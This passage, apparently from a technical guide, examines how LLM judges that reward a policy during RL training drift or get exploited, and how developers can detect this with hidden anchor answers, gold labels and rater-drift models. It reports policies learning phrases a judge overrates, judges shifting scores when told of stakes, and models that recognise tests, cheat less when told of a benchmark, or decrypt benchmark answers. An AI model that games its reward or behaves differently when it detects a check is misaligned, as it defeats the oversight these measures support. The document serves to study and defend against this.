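A developer can prevent every change described so far by using downloaded weights, a frozen rubric and prompt, a fresh context for each answer, and serving software that always adds numbers in the same order. The judge then gives the same verdict on the same answer throughout the run. It can still become less accurate, because the policy's answers keep changing.

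Suppose a criterion requires an answer to tell the reader when to see a doctor. The judge wrongly accepts 90% of failing answers that close with "seek help if needed" and 10% of other failing answers. If one failing answer in 20 has that closing line at the start of the run, the judge wrongly accepts 14% of failing answers overall. If half of them have it by update 600, the judge wrongly accepts 50%, even though its error rate for each kind of answer hasn't changed.

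A pilot could easily miss this weakness, because only seven or eight of 150 failing answers from the untrained policy would contain the phrase. Training then makes the phrase more common, because the judge overrates answers that contain it. Random scoring errors tend to cancel out over many groups, but an error that always favours the same habit keeps pushing the policy towards it.

### Why accuracy depends on who wrote the answers

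Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a formal version of this argument for reward models. They treat the problem as *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right response to each input doesn't. The argument has five steps:

1. The starting policy, $\pi^1$, writes pairs of answers, and people choose the better answer in each pair.
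2. A reward model learns to predict these choices. Training looks for the parameters that minimize its average prediction error, $\mathcal{L}$, on pairs from $\pi^1$.
3. The reward model can't reproduce human judgement perfectly, so it has to make errors somewhere. They cost least on answers that $\pi^1$ rarely writes. Even with unlimited data, training can only find the best parameters for $\pi^1$'s answers, $\theta^\circ$.
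4. After some updates, the policy has become $\pi^i$ and writes different answers. The best parameters for these answers are $\theta^*$.
5. By definition, no parameters do better than $\theta^*$ on the new answers:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are typically equal only at the first update, before the policy has changed. More labelled answers from the starting policy wouldn't close the gap, since the definition of $\theta^\circ$ already assumes an unlimited supply. The argument depends on step 3, because there would be no gap if the reward model could match human judgement everywhere.

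The inequality doesn't apply directly to a prompted judge, because nobody fits one to the starting policy's answers in this way. But developers choose a rubric's examples and its rules for borderline cases after reading answers from that policy, which can tune the judge to those answers much as fitting would.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which the true reward is known and the reward model is a very small network. As the policy changed, the reward model ranked pairs of the policy's new outputs less and less accurately, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

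The direct remedy is to have people label answers from the current policy. Because this is slow and expensive, Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving each pair a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi^1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $a_w$ is the answer people preferred, and $a_l$ is the other one. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each answer, the pair counts four times as much. In the toy task, reweighting restored much of the lost accuracy and let the policy keep improving.

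On a summarization task, the full method raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a larger reward model used in place of human readers. Reweighting can explain only part of this gain, because the method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, measuring it from a more recent version of the policy. In a comparison of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers also flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The experiments therefore support the diagnosis better than they support reweighting as the remedy.

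Reweighting also can't show what people think of a phrase, such as "seek help if needed", if hardly any of the old pairs contain it.

### Did the judge change, or the images?

A training run for an image model shows how hard it can be to identify input shift afterwards. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a virtual try-on model under four reward designs. The model takes a photo of a person and a picture of a garment and produces an image of the person wearing it. GPT-5-mini was the judge for all four designs, and a stronger model, GPT-5, counted the errors in the results, weighted by severity. The table gives GPT-5's average counts for garments photographed flat. The average before GRPO training was 6.02.

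| Reward design | What the judge returns | Errors after 60 steps | Side effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | One overall mark from 0 to 1 | 5.37 | Stronger colours and contrast |
| Rubric | Pass or fail on each criterion in a list written for that pair of pictures | 5.60 | Blurred fabric details |
| Explicit error count | A list of errors with their severity | 6.03 | Early decline in the reward |
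| Implicit error count | Scores on five aspects, after counting errors internally | 5.31 | Altered backgrounds |

With the same judge model and starting policy, different reward designs led to different faults. A developer would therefore struggle to collect examples of the policy's later answers before training starts.

In the rubric run, the judge marked 11% of the criteria as failed in steps 1 to 5 and 14% in steps 6 to 19. The rate fell to 3% around step 40, when the reward peaked, then rose to 15% at step 60 and 19% by the end. Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the same judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality at different times. They call the reward non-stationary, meaning its standard changed during the run.

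However, each of these rates comes from new images, and the study does not report rescoring saved ones. A simpler explanation is that the images improved and then got worse. GPT-5's error count followed the same pattern, falling from 6.02 before training to 5.06 at step 40, then rising to 5.60 at step 60.

Image quality doesn't fully explain the judge's failure rate. At step 60, GPT-5 still counted fewer errors than before training, but the judge marked criteria as failed more often than in the first five steps. That could be judge drift, but it could also be chance, because each step used only three pairs of pictures, so the rate for the first five steps comes from about 15 pairs, each with its own rubric. The two measures also cover different images, since GPT-5 counted errors on a separate test set.

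The low rate at step 40 may be misleading too. The share of failed criteria had dropped by almost three-quarters since the first steps, while GPT-5's count was only 16% lower than before training. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the policy could have produced a gap like this by learning to satisfy the rubric without fixing the underlying faults. Generic criteria may have made this easier. In one group the researchers examined, 19 of the 37 criteria checked for general defects such as duplicated limbs, and every image passed them.

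Rescoring saved outputs would show whether the judge had changed. A developer would send the images from steps 5, 40 and 60 back to the judge on the same day, each with its original rubric. If the judge again failed about 11%, 3% and 15% of the criteria, its standard would be the same, and the images or their rubrics would explain the difference. If it now failed 15% on the images from step 40, the judge would have changed. To separate the effect of the images from that of the rubrics, the developer could load the policy saved at each step, generate images for the same 100 pairs of pictures, and use one fixed rubric for each pair. People would still have to look at the images to check whether those from step 40 were as good as their scores.

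#### Why listing the errors added noise

The explicit error count was the only one of the four designs that failed to improve the policy, although it seems the most transparent. In one group of eight images, the target was a dress with long sheer sleeves. The judge listed no errors for an image without the sleeves and gave it a perfect reward of 1. An image with the correct sleeves got 0.874 because the judge noticed two smaller faults in it. Across the group, the judge listed between 0 and 17 errors per image.

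An explicit error list is noisy because its length depends on which faults the judge mentions and how it divides them. It can describe one bad seam as a single error or as three, and leave out a missing sleeve. With the implicit count, the judge scores each aspect directly, so the wording of its comments doesn't enter the reward. Around step 40, the explicit lists were empty for 24.5% of images and contained as many as 26 errors for others. The implicit design's error summaries had a median of 5 errors and a maximum of 10, and none were empty.

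Ikezogwo and colleagues also rescaled the rewards within each group, but this preserves the order of the images, so it couldn't correct the ranking of the two dresses. For their final evaluation, they had GPT-5 pool the errors it found across a group, such as a missing sleeve, and then check every image for each error. In a small test with 25 groups, this method picked the human raters' favourite image 60% of the time, compared with 30% for direct scores or rubrics.

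### How fine-tuned judges age

A judge can also lose accuracy when it scores answers from newer models that never trained against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with competition-style maths problems. They split the answering models into an older, weaker group that solved 17% to 26% of the problems and a newer, stronger group that solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the correct answer both times.

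The researchers fine-tuned three judge models, each in three ways, on answers from the older group and separately on answers from the newer group. They call a judge *future-proof* if it was trained on older answers and stays accurate on newer ones, and *backward compatible* if it was trained on newer answers and can replace the old judge on older ones without losing accuracy.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy across nine judges, in percentage points |
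|---|---|
| Old judge: newer answers compared with older ones | −0.9 to −6.2 |
| On newer answers: new judge compared with old judge | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| On older answers: new judge compared with old judge | −3.3 to +2.1 |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Unfamiliarity explains this better than difficulty does, because in eight of nine cases the newer answers were easier than the older ones for judges that had trained on them. For three of the old judges, further training on newer answers cut the loss by roughly half or more. The new judges were mostly backward compatible, although some lost up to 3 points on older answers.

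Judges often lose more accuracy on unfamiliar questions than on unfamiliar answers. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers, both to questions from the judges' training and to questions they hadn't trained on. Accuracy was lower on the unfamiliar questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A developer who adds new prompts during a run should therefore test the judge on them.

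These losses may not carry over directly to a training run. Two generations of models can differ more than a policy does between update 100 and update 600, so the loss in a run could be smaller. But the newer models weren't trained to score well with these judges. A policy in training is rewarded for whatever its judge overrates, so its answers could mislead that judge much more than a new model's would.

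### Measuring the gap with known answers

A developer needs a gold label for every answer to track a judge's accuracy throughout a run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) got these labels automatically by training on maths problems with known solutions. Their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 256 answers at each of 100 steps. A program checked all 25,600 answers against the solutions and recorded the results, but the reward came only from the judge.

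The judge, a model with about 27 billion parameters, estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers adjusted its estimates using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the adjustment. For comparison, they trained another policy with a second judge, which was built on the same underlying model but took its probabilities from the ordinary next-token output.

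*Calibration error* measures how far such probabilities are from the truth. Answers are sorted into ten groups by score, and the error is the average gap between each group's average score and its share of correct answers, with larger groups given more weight. It was 0.074 for the main judge and 0.141 for the comparison judge. Both figures pool the whole run, so they can't show whether calibration changed along the way.

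The gap between the judge's reward and the policy's true accuracy is more informative about input shift. The main judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below its policy's accuracy for all 100 steps, and the comparison judge's stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below. Neither judge came to overrate its policy on average, even though the main policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a separate maths test. Training on the known solutions produced almost the same result, 76.9%.

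An average gap can stay steady while wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both increase. The experiment was also short, included only one run per reward, and used a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. A larger policy in a longer run would have more opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

The same judge did become overconfident when the problems changed. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The judge's probabilities, like kappa, depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, and the researchers had adjusted them on a set with a larger share of correct answers. The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout this run, so the overconfidence more likely came from the new problems than from anything the policy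 learned.

The judge's accuracy also varied by subject. In a separate test on other models' answers, those the judge gave an unadjusted probability above 0.9 of being correct were right 94% of the time on a broad knowledge test but only 74% of the time for code. A model that reads a program without running it can easily miss a bug.

#### From maths to open-ended answers

Known-answer problems provide a gold label for every answer with almost no effort, so developers can see when a judge's accuracy begins to fall and on which kinds of problem. They can also train a second policy on the correct answers and see which habits it develops. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the average answer from the policy trained with the judge grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Answers from the policy trained on the known solutions grew almost as much, to 1,049 tokens, so longer reasoning was probably a useful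 skill rather than padding to please the judge. Open-ended tasks don't allow this comparison, so a developer who sees health advice getting longer has to ask people whether the extra text helps.

A steady gap in maths is weak evidence about health advice or cover letters. The judge in the maths run only had to decide whether the final result was right. A health answer can be vague, falsely reassuring or incomplete in ways that a maths answer can't, and a policy can learn a bad habit on one kind of prompt without using it on another. If a run mixes maths with open-ended prompts, growing errors on the maths are a good reason to check everything else, but steady results don't justify skipping that check.

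### Fresh answers need gold labels

An anchor set of any size can't detect input shift, because an unchanged judge gives the old answers the same verdicts as before. To detect it, a developer has to sample fresh answers from the current policy and have experts label them.

Most of these answers should be a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's current error rate. A smaller sample can come from the highest-scoring answers, which are likely to include more overrated ones. The results from the two samples should be reported separately, because the second will usually overstate the judge's overall error rate.

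Suppose experts read 100 answers that passed the doctor criterion at update 100 and find that 10 should have failed. At update 600, they read another 100 and find that 25 should have failed. The increase is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is probably not due to chance. With samples of this size, a rise from 10 to 15 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

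In the example run, experts who labelled 100 random answers every 100 updates would label 1,000 answers in total. Checking all ten criteria would take 10,000 decisions, more than three times the 3,000 in the pilot. If that is too many, a team could check only three criteria each time, the two whose pass rates have risen most and one chosen at random, which would reduce the total to 3,000. The random choice is needed because the judge can become less accurate on a criterion while its pass rate stays level.

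Many training programs already measure how far the policy has moved from a reference model, so a developer can also start the next round of labelling early when the policy has moved unusually far since the last one. New prompts are another reason to label early.

Experts' own standards can shift over a long run, so each batch should include some answers they labelled in earlier rounds. Once the experts have finished labelling, the new answers can join the anchor set with their labels, so that later checks for judge drift cover the kinds of answers the policy has recently learned to write.

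## Checking a judge without changing how it scores

Rescoring an anchor set reveals judge drift only if the judge treats the anchors like any other answers. Observational researchers distrust this kind of assumption because of *reactivity*, a change in behaviour caused by measuring it. Observers may code differently when they know that someone is checking their work, and the people they observe may also behave differently when watched, often called the Hawthorne effect. *Methods and measures in food service food safety research* warns of this effect when a researcher stands in a kitchen watching the staff. People get used to routine filming, according to *Measures of Facilitator Competent Adherence Used in Parenting Programs*, so recording every session reduces the effect.

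In a training run, the judge is the observer and the policy is the one observed.

### Observers who think nobody is checking

In *Reliability assessment of observation data*, Reid (1970) trained observers to code behaviour from videotape, then led them to believe that nobody could check their accuracy any longer, but kept checking it in secret. Between the end of training and the first secret check, their agreement with a prepared set of correct codes fell by an average of 25 percentage points, and every observer became less accurate. The code was complex, with 33 categories, and the median observer had only six hours of training.

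*Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability* (Taplin and Reid, 1973) tested whether expecting to be checked would prevent the drop. Eighteen students coded a film of mothers and their children, one five-minute segment a day for 12 days. Training ended once a student reached 70% agreement with the correct codes on two consecutive days. The researchers scored every session, but they told six students that nobody would check their later work, six that someone would check a random 20% of it, and six that there would be announced spot checks.

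Average agreement fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% on the next day, with no significant difference between the groups. The warning about random checks didn't prevent the drop, although a moderate benefit could easily go undetected with only six students per group. The spot-check group was more accurate on the two announced days than on the days around them. The other groups didn't improve on those days, so easier film probably doesn't explain the difference.

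The initial drop is weaker evidence of reactivity, because other things changed at the same time. The students stopped getting feedback. Training ended just after two good days, so some decline was likely anyway. Everyone also saw the film in the same order, and agreement tended to be lower on segments with more varied behaviour (a correlation of −0.52). The rise on announced days is harder to explain without reactivity. In *The efficacy of the spot-check procedure in maintaining the reliability of data*, Reid and DeMaster (1972) found the same pattern in two pairs of observers, who were more accurate than in training during every announced check and less accurate between checks.

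Announced checks can also change the standard that observers apply. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues had two assessors check the same observers, and each assessor used a different version of the code. One might count whispering as disruptive while the other ignored it. The observers knew about only one assessor, and they agreed more with that one. When they didn't know about any check, they agreed much less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behaviour than either. Inexperience is an unlikely cause, since Taplin and Reid note that these observers had at least three months' experience and a code with only nine categories. A high score on an announced check may therefore show how well an observer can match the checker, but be a poor guide to the rest of the data.

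A language model judge that starts every call from a blank context can't remember that its training has ended or that a supervisor has left the room. It can react to a check only if something in the current call reveals it. This makes checks much easier to hide than they were for Reid, but every word in the judge's prompt has to be examined for anything that could reveal a check.

### What the scorer expects to find

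Expectations can influence a scorer even when nobody is checking the scores. Kazdin's 1977 review lists observers' expectations and feedback from researchers among the things that can distort agreement between observers. The evidence for people is mixed. In *Field evaluation of observer bias under covert and overt monitoring*, seven women coded behaviour in family homes. Five knew which families were in therapy and whether treatment had begun, and two didn't. The study was small and did not detect any slant in the informed observers' reports based on a family's status. But these observers reported more deviant behaviour in all families when they knew that someone was checking their reliability.

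Taplin and Reid suspected an expectation effect in their own experiment. Students trained by the professor were less reliable than those trained by either of two graduate assistants. The professor had run the first study of observer drift and might have conveyed that accuracy would fall. But the experiment had only one professor, so status or teaching style could also explain the difference.

A stated expectation can strongly affect a language model judge's verdicts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges a record of another model's work on a task, along with tools to check the result, such as database queries. Each judge assessed each case three times without a note and three times with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Depending on the judge and the tasks, up to 40% of the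 majority verdicts that were correct without the note became wrong with it.

The content of the note mattered more than its presence. In a further test with one judge, a note that named a source but stated no conclusion had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of the same length. A confident claim from an expert had the largest effect. Even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

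When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was warned not to defer to earlier reviews, it abandoned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18% without the warning. But it also used the note to correct only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Brown and colleagues therefore argue for teaching judges to weigh such notes rather than ignore them. For a training run, leaving the notes out is simpler. If an automatic filter flags an answer as possible reward hacking, the developer can store the flag in a separate log and compare it with the judge's verdict later.

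Labels can shift a judge's scores even when they state no conclusion. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then to rate one another's choices on a scale from 1 to 7. Because no model wrote any text, a judge couldn't recognize its own style. The average rating was about 4.9 when the prompt called a set of ingredients "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it credited "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the first label. Without labels, judges showed no overall preference for their own choices after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges. This result excludes two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two neighbouring scores.

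File names can have a similar influence. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that judges scored identical texts differently depending on the file name, and that the direction and size of the effect often depended on the text. Correcting for the average effect would therefore leave much of the bias in place, and the study recommends scrambling such information before scoring. None of these experiments showed the judge a training step, but a file called "update_0900" could suggest a well-trained policy, and one called "anchor_fail_17" would reveal the expected verdict.

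### Telling the judge what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges score differently when told what their scores will lead to. They assembled 1,520 fixed answers to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test safety, and MT-Bench, which tests general quality. The answers included safe responses, refusals, plainly harmful responses and borderline ones, such as an accurate account of how household chemicals react that leaves out the safety warnings.

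Three judges labelled each answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts, making 18,240 judgments in total. One prompt was neutral. The other three each added a short note about the consequences of the scores: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

The largest shift on the two safety sets came from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model judging HarmBench's borderline answers. It labeled 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the deployment note, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that mentioning stakes makes judges systematically lenient, which they call "evaluation faking".

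The detailed results support a narrower conclusion. The table counts how often the share of unsafe verdicts moved in each direction across all combinations of judge, answer type and note.

| Prompt set | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| MT-Bench | 13 | 3 | 14 |

The leniency is clear only on HarmBench. Under the same deployment note, DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter on WildGuard's borderline answers, with unsafe verdicts rising from 34.9% to 37.2%. On MT-Bench, all three judges became stricter towards refusals under every note, although DeepSeek-R1 has results for only about ten of the 80 refusals. The study reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and note across the two safety sets, but the average drops calculated from its detailed figures are 0.3 to 2.6 points.

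The significance tests also overstate the evidence. The main test counts 58 of the 72 combinations on the safety sets as lenient, including those with no change. The detailed figures show 46 lenient, 10 unchanged and 16 stricter. The split is still lopsided, but the test wrongly treats the 72 results as independent. The three notes share one neutral baseline for each judge and answer type, so a baseline that was high by chance would make all three notes appear to cause leniency. DeepSeek-R1's results are the most vulnerable to this problem because it ran with random sampling and judged each answer only once per prompt.

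Gupta and colleagues individually tested only five combinations, chosen for their large shifts, and all five passed the usual 5% threshold. Selecting large shifts makes low p-values more likely even without a real effect, and a standard correction for 72 comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0007. For three of the five, they report only that the p-value was below 0.01 or 0.05. The best evidence comes from HarmBench's borderline answers, where unsafe verdicts fell by 2.3 to 9.8 points for all three judges under all three notes.

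Even there, the cause is uncertain, because no condition added a neutral note of the same length. Any extra text marked as important may have had the same effect on the judges. A shift towards leniency can also correct mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10% of HarmBench's safe answers unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 7.3% under each of the notes.

"Faking" implies that a judge recognized the right verdict and gave another. The evidence offered that anything was hidden is a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which found no mention of the stakes. But a prompt can influence a model without the model mentioning it, so ordinary sensitivity to wording would produce the same result. The search may also have failed. It found no matches at all, even for "production" and "consequence", which could easily come up in thousands of discussions of drugs, weapons and other dangers.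 Searching a few texts known to contain the keywords would have shown whether it worked.

The experiment still gives a developer good reason to leave consequences out of the judge's prompt. A judge needs the criteria, but it can apply them without being told that a low score will lead to retraining. A note about consequences in every call might bias the scores by a steady amount. If the note appears in only the ordinary calls or only the anchor calls, the anchors no longer measure the judge that is training the policy.

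### Showing the judge what others answered

When several models work on a task together, the judge may see their discussion as well as the final answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured how seeing the discussion affects ratings in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. A model answered a question, read six short responses attributed to named people, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once with the six responses in view and once without them.

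A statistical model summarized each judge's reaction in one number, which is positive if seeing the six responses raised ratings when all were correct and lowered them when all were wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the number was +0.64 for Mistral 7B and close to zero for Qwen2.5 7B. It was negative for the other four judges, perhaps because an ordinary answer looks better beside six wrong ones. A judge that raised its ratings equally in both cases would also get a number near zero, so this summary can miss some reactions.

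Because judges react in opposite directions, no single correction would work for all of them. In GRPO, answers to the same prompt might come with different discussions, and the judge's reaction to those discussions would then contribute to the differences in reward. A developer who wants to reward only the answer should hide the discussion from the judge. If the discussion is relevant, for example because the run aims to improve teamwork, the judge can rate the answer first and the discussion in a separate call. The developer should also hide earlier scores, since Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a low one pulls ratings down.

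Guerra and colleagues also checked their judges with answers known to be right or wrong. When the prompt included the correct answer, the judges gave right answers a 4 or 5 in 97.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% when it didn't. The average gap between the scores for right and wrong answers was 3.30 points with the correct answer in the prompt and 1.59 without it. If anchor calls include a reference answer and ordinary calls don't, the anchors will make the judge look much more accurate than it is during training.

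### Hiding anchors among ordinary answers

A hidden check sends anchors to the judge in exactly the same form as the policy's new answers. In the example run, a developer could add five anchors to the 512 answers in each update. Over 1,000 updates, a set of 500 anchors would then come round ten times, at a cost of 50,000 extra verdicts, or about 1% of the total. The setup takes five steps:

1. Choose anchors that look like ordinary answers. Real answers from the policy are better than ones written for the purpose, and private prompts are better than public benchmarks, which the judge model may have seen in its own training.
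2. Put the anchors in the same queue as the new answers, in random positions, and use the same program to build the prompts. If the judge scores several answers in one context, the anchors need ordinary neighbours too.
3. Replace file names and identifiers with random codes. Remove the training step, the name of the model that wrote the answer, earlier scores, reviewers' notes and anything about consequences. The gold labels stay in a separate file that the judge can't read.
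4. Compare the full text of some anchor calls with that of ordinary calls. Once the question, rubric and answer have been removed, the rest should match character for character.
5. Set aside the anchors' scores before GRPO calculates any advantages. The current policy didn't write those answers, and their scores would distort the group averages.

Some anchors should be answers that ought to fail, such as an empty answer or one that ends with "seek help if needed" but never says when to see a doctor. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends planting cases like these and raising an alarm if any of them pass. It also recommends hiding part of the data from anything that proposes changes to the system. For a judge, that means nobody should use the hidden anchors as examples in the rubric or to tune the prompt. A judge tuned on those anchors could do well on the check without getting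 better at scoring new answers.

The pilot needs a similar safeguard. Reid's observers looked reliable under test conditions but did worse in their actual work, and a judge can do the same if the run uses a different prompt or a busier server than the pilot did. Before training starts, the developer can send the pilot's 300 answers through the run's own software, which takes 3,000 verdicts, and compare the results with the earlier verdicts. If more verdicts change than changed between the pilot's repeated calls, the pilot's reliability figures don't describe the judge that will train the policy.

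The experts who supply gold labels are human observers, so the classic experiments apply to them directly. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict or know which update an answer came from, because either could suggest what to expect. A second person can check the experts by independently labelling some of the same answers. The experts can know about this check, but they shouldn't know which answers it covers or whose labels will serve as the standard. Otherwise they might take extra care over those answers, or shift towards the checker's reading of the rubric as Romanczyk's observers did.

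### When the policy recognizes a test

The policy can also react to being tested, and developers' reports from 2026 suggest that its reaction depends on what the test appears to measure. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's objective substantially raised its success rate if the stated objective was correct and lowered it if not. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. For some models, though, simply announcing a test can matter. In a small outside test, peralice (2026), in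 *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. A developer who wants to know what the policy is learning should therefore have experts label answers from the training run itself, because answers to a separate set of test prompts may show better or worse behaviour than the judge is rewarding.

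## Detecting drift during the run

Hidden anchors let the developer collect verdicts on the same answers throughout the run. Some of these verdicts will differ from earlier ones by chance, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when the judge itself has changed. Testing companies and research groups have long needed similar rules for human scorers.

### How human scoring projects catch drift

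The simplest check is double coding, in which a second person codes a sample of the same material. Deinzer, Shankar-Subramanian and colleagues used it in *Good role models?* (2021), for which they filmed 66 parents brushing their teeth. Every coder first passed a calibration test on practice videos, with an intraclass correlation of at least 0.9 against existing codes. One coder then recorded the brushing movements in all the videos. Another trained coder independently coded ten random videos, and the comparison showed that the first coder had drifted. The second coder then recoded the movements in every video, and a third person double-coded ten of them.

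With only ten videos, one can distort the result. One parent's movements were so ambiguous that including that video lowered the ICC for vertical brushing from 0.96 to 0.64. Double coding alone also can't show which coder has drifted.

Recertification avoids that ambiguity by comparing each rater's scores with gold ratings. In Ontario, clinicians use a standard scale to rate how well children with mental health problems function, and they requalify by scoring written case histories. Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012), in *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, followed 315 of these clinicians, 193 of whom were still taking part after three years. The average correlation between their total scores and the gold ratings was 0.990 at first, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. On one subscale, behaviour towards others, the correlation fell from 0.953 to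 0.885 after a year, then recovered to 0.945.

These correlations may make the clinicians look steadier than they were, because correlations do not detect a uniform change in severity. Written cases are also easier to score consistently than real ones. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reliability was 0.90 on written cases and 0.66 on real case data.

Testing companies check their raters more often. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes calibration as a way to control drift during and between scoring periods. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a check that resembles hidden anchors, in which supervisors mix expert-scored responses into the live pool. If raters miss the required standard, supervisors retrain them, rescore their work or dismiss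 them.

When an exam question returns in a later year, the testing company may have its current raters rescore some of the old answers, a practice called trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) explains that the choice of old answers can create the appearance of drift. Suppose a judge passes 80% of all answers, and on a second reading reverses 5% of its passes and 20% of its failures. In every 100 answers, four switch in each direction, so the pass rate stays at 80%. But if a developer builds an anchor set with equal numbers of passes and failures, the same reversal rates raise the pass rate from 50% to 57.5%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

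| Anchors, grouped by first verdict | Passes at first | Passes when the same judge rescores them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that passed | 100 | 95 |
| 100 that failed | 0 | 20 |
| All 200 | 100 | 115 |

The pass rate rises from 50% to 57.5%, although the judge hasn't changed. The error arises because the developer picked the anchors by their first verdicts, some of which were flukes.

Donoghue and Sgammato correct for this by taking a second set of scores from the original occasion and comparing it with the later scores within each original score level. In their simulations, the usual paired test raised far too many false alarms when the same number of answers was drawn from each score level. The corrected comparison kept the average false-alarm rate at about 2%, however the answers were chosen. A developer can also avoid the problem by selecting anchors based on their gold labels instead of the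 judge's own verdicts.

### Models in which severity changes over time

The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for exams with several raters, estimates the quality of each answer and the severity of each rater together. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, starts from a version in which every rater has a separate severity for each period. It can be written in terms of the odds of one score against the score just below it:

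$$\log \frac{P_{jrt}(k)}{P_{jrt}(k-1)} = D\,(\theta_j - \beta_{rt} - d_k)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of answer $j$, $\beta_{rt}$ is the severity of rater $r$ in period $t$, and $d_k$ is the difficulty of moving up from score $k-1$ to score $k$. The constant $D = 1.7$ only sets the units. For a yes-or-no verdict with $d_k = 0$, an answer whose quality equals the judge's severity has a 50% chance of passing. If the judge's severity then rises by 0.3, the chance falls to 38%.

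Anchors give the model the connection it needs between periods because their quality stays the same. If a single judge scored only new answers at each update, the model couldn't tell worse answers from a stricter judge, because both would produce the same scores.

Uto adds the assumption that a rater's severity in one period is close to its value in the period before:

$$\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\, \sigma_r)$$

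A rater with a larger $\sigma_r$ drifts more. In simulations where every rater scored every answer, this assumption cut the average error in the severity estimates from 0.24 to 0.17. When only two raters scored each answer, it cut the error from 0.40 to 0.28, so the assumption helps more when data are scarce.

The assumption suits gradual drift in human raters better than the sudden replacement of a language model judge. When Uto configured the model for very little drift and fitted it to sparse data, the estimated changes in severity were too small. A developer who uses such a model should therefore allow for sudden jumps, or start a new severity estimate at every known version change.

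A rater's *discrimination*, or how sharply the scores separate good work from poor work, can drift as well as its severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) allows both to change during a scoring session. It also allows a rater's bias to depend on the previous case, which doesn't apply to a judge that starts each call from a blank context, but such a judge can still lose discrimination. If it begins to accept more bad answers and reject more good ones, its pass rate can stay the same while the policy gets a much poorer signal.

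### Drift that agreement can't reveal

Double coding within a group won't detect the consensual drift that Hillen et al. describe, in which coders who discuss their work move away from the manual while still agreeing with each other.

Language model judges can drift together. Two judges from one model family may share training data, a provider and serving software, and developers often give them the same rubric and prompt. Suppose two such judges each pass 60 of 100 anchors and agree on 90. After an edit to their shared prompt, each passes 75 and they still agree on 90. Their agreement rate hasn't changed, and only comparing their verdicts with the gold labels shows that both have become more lenient.

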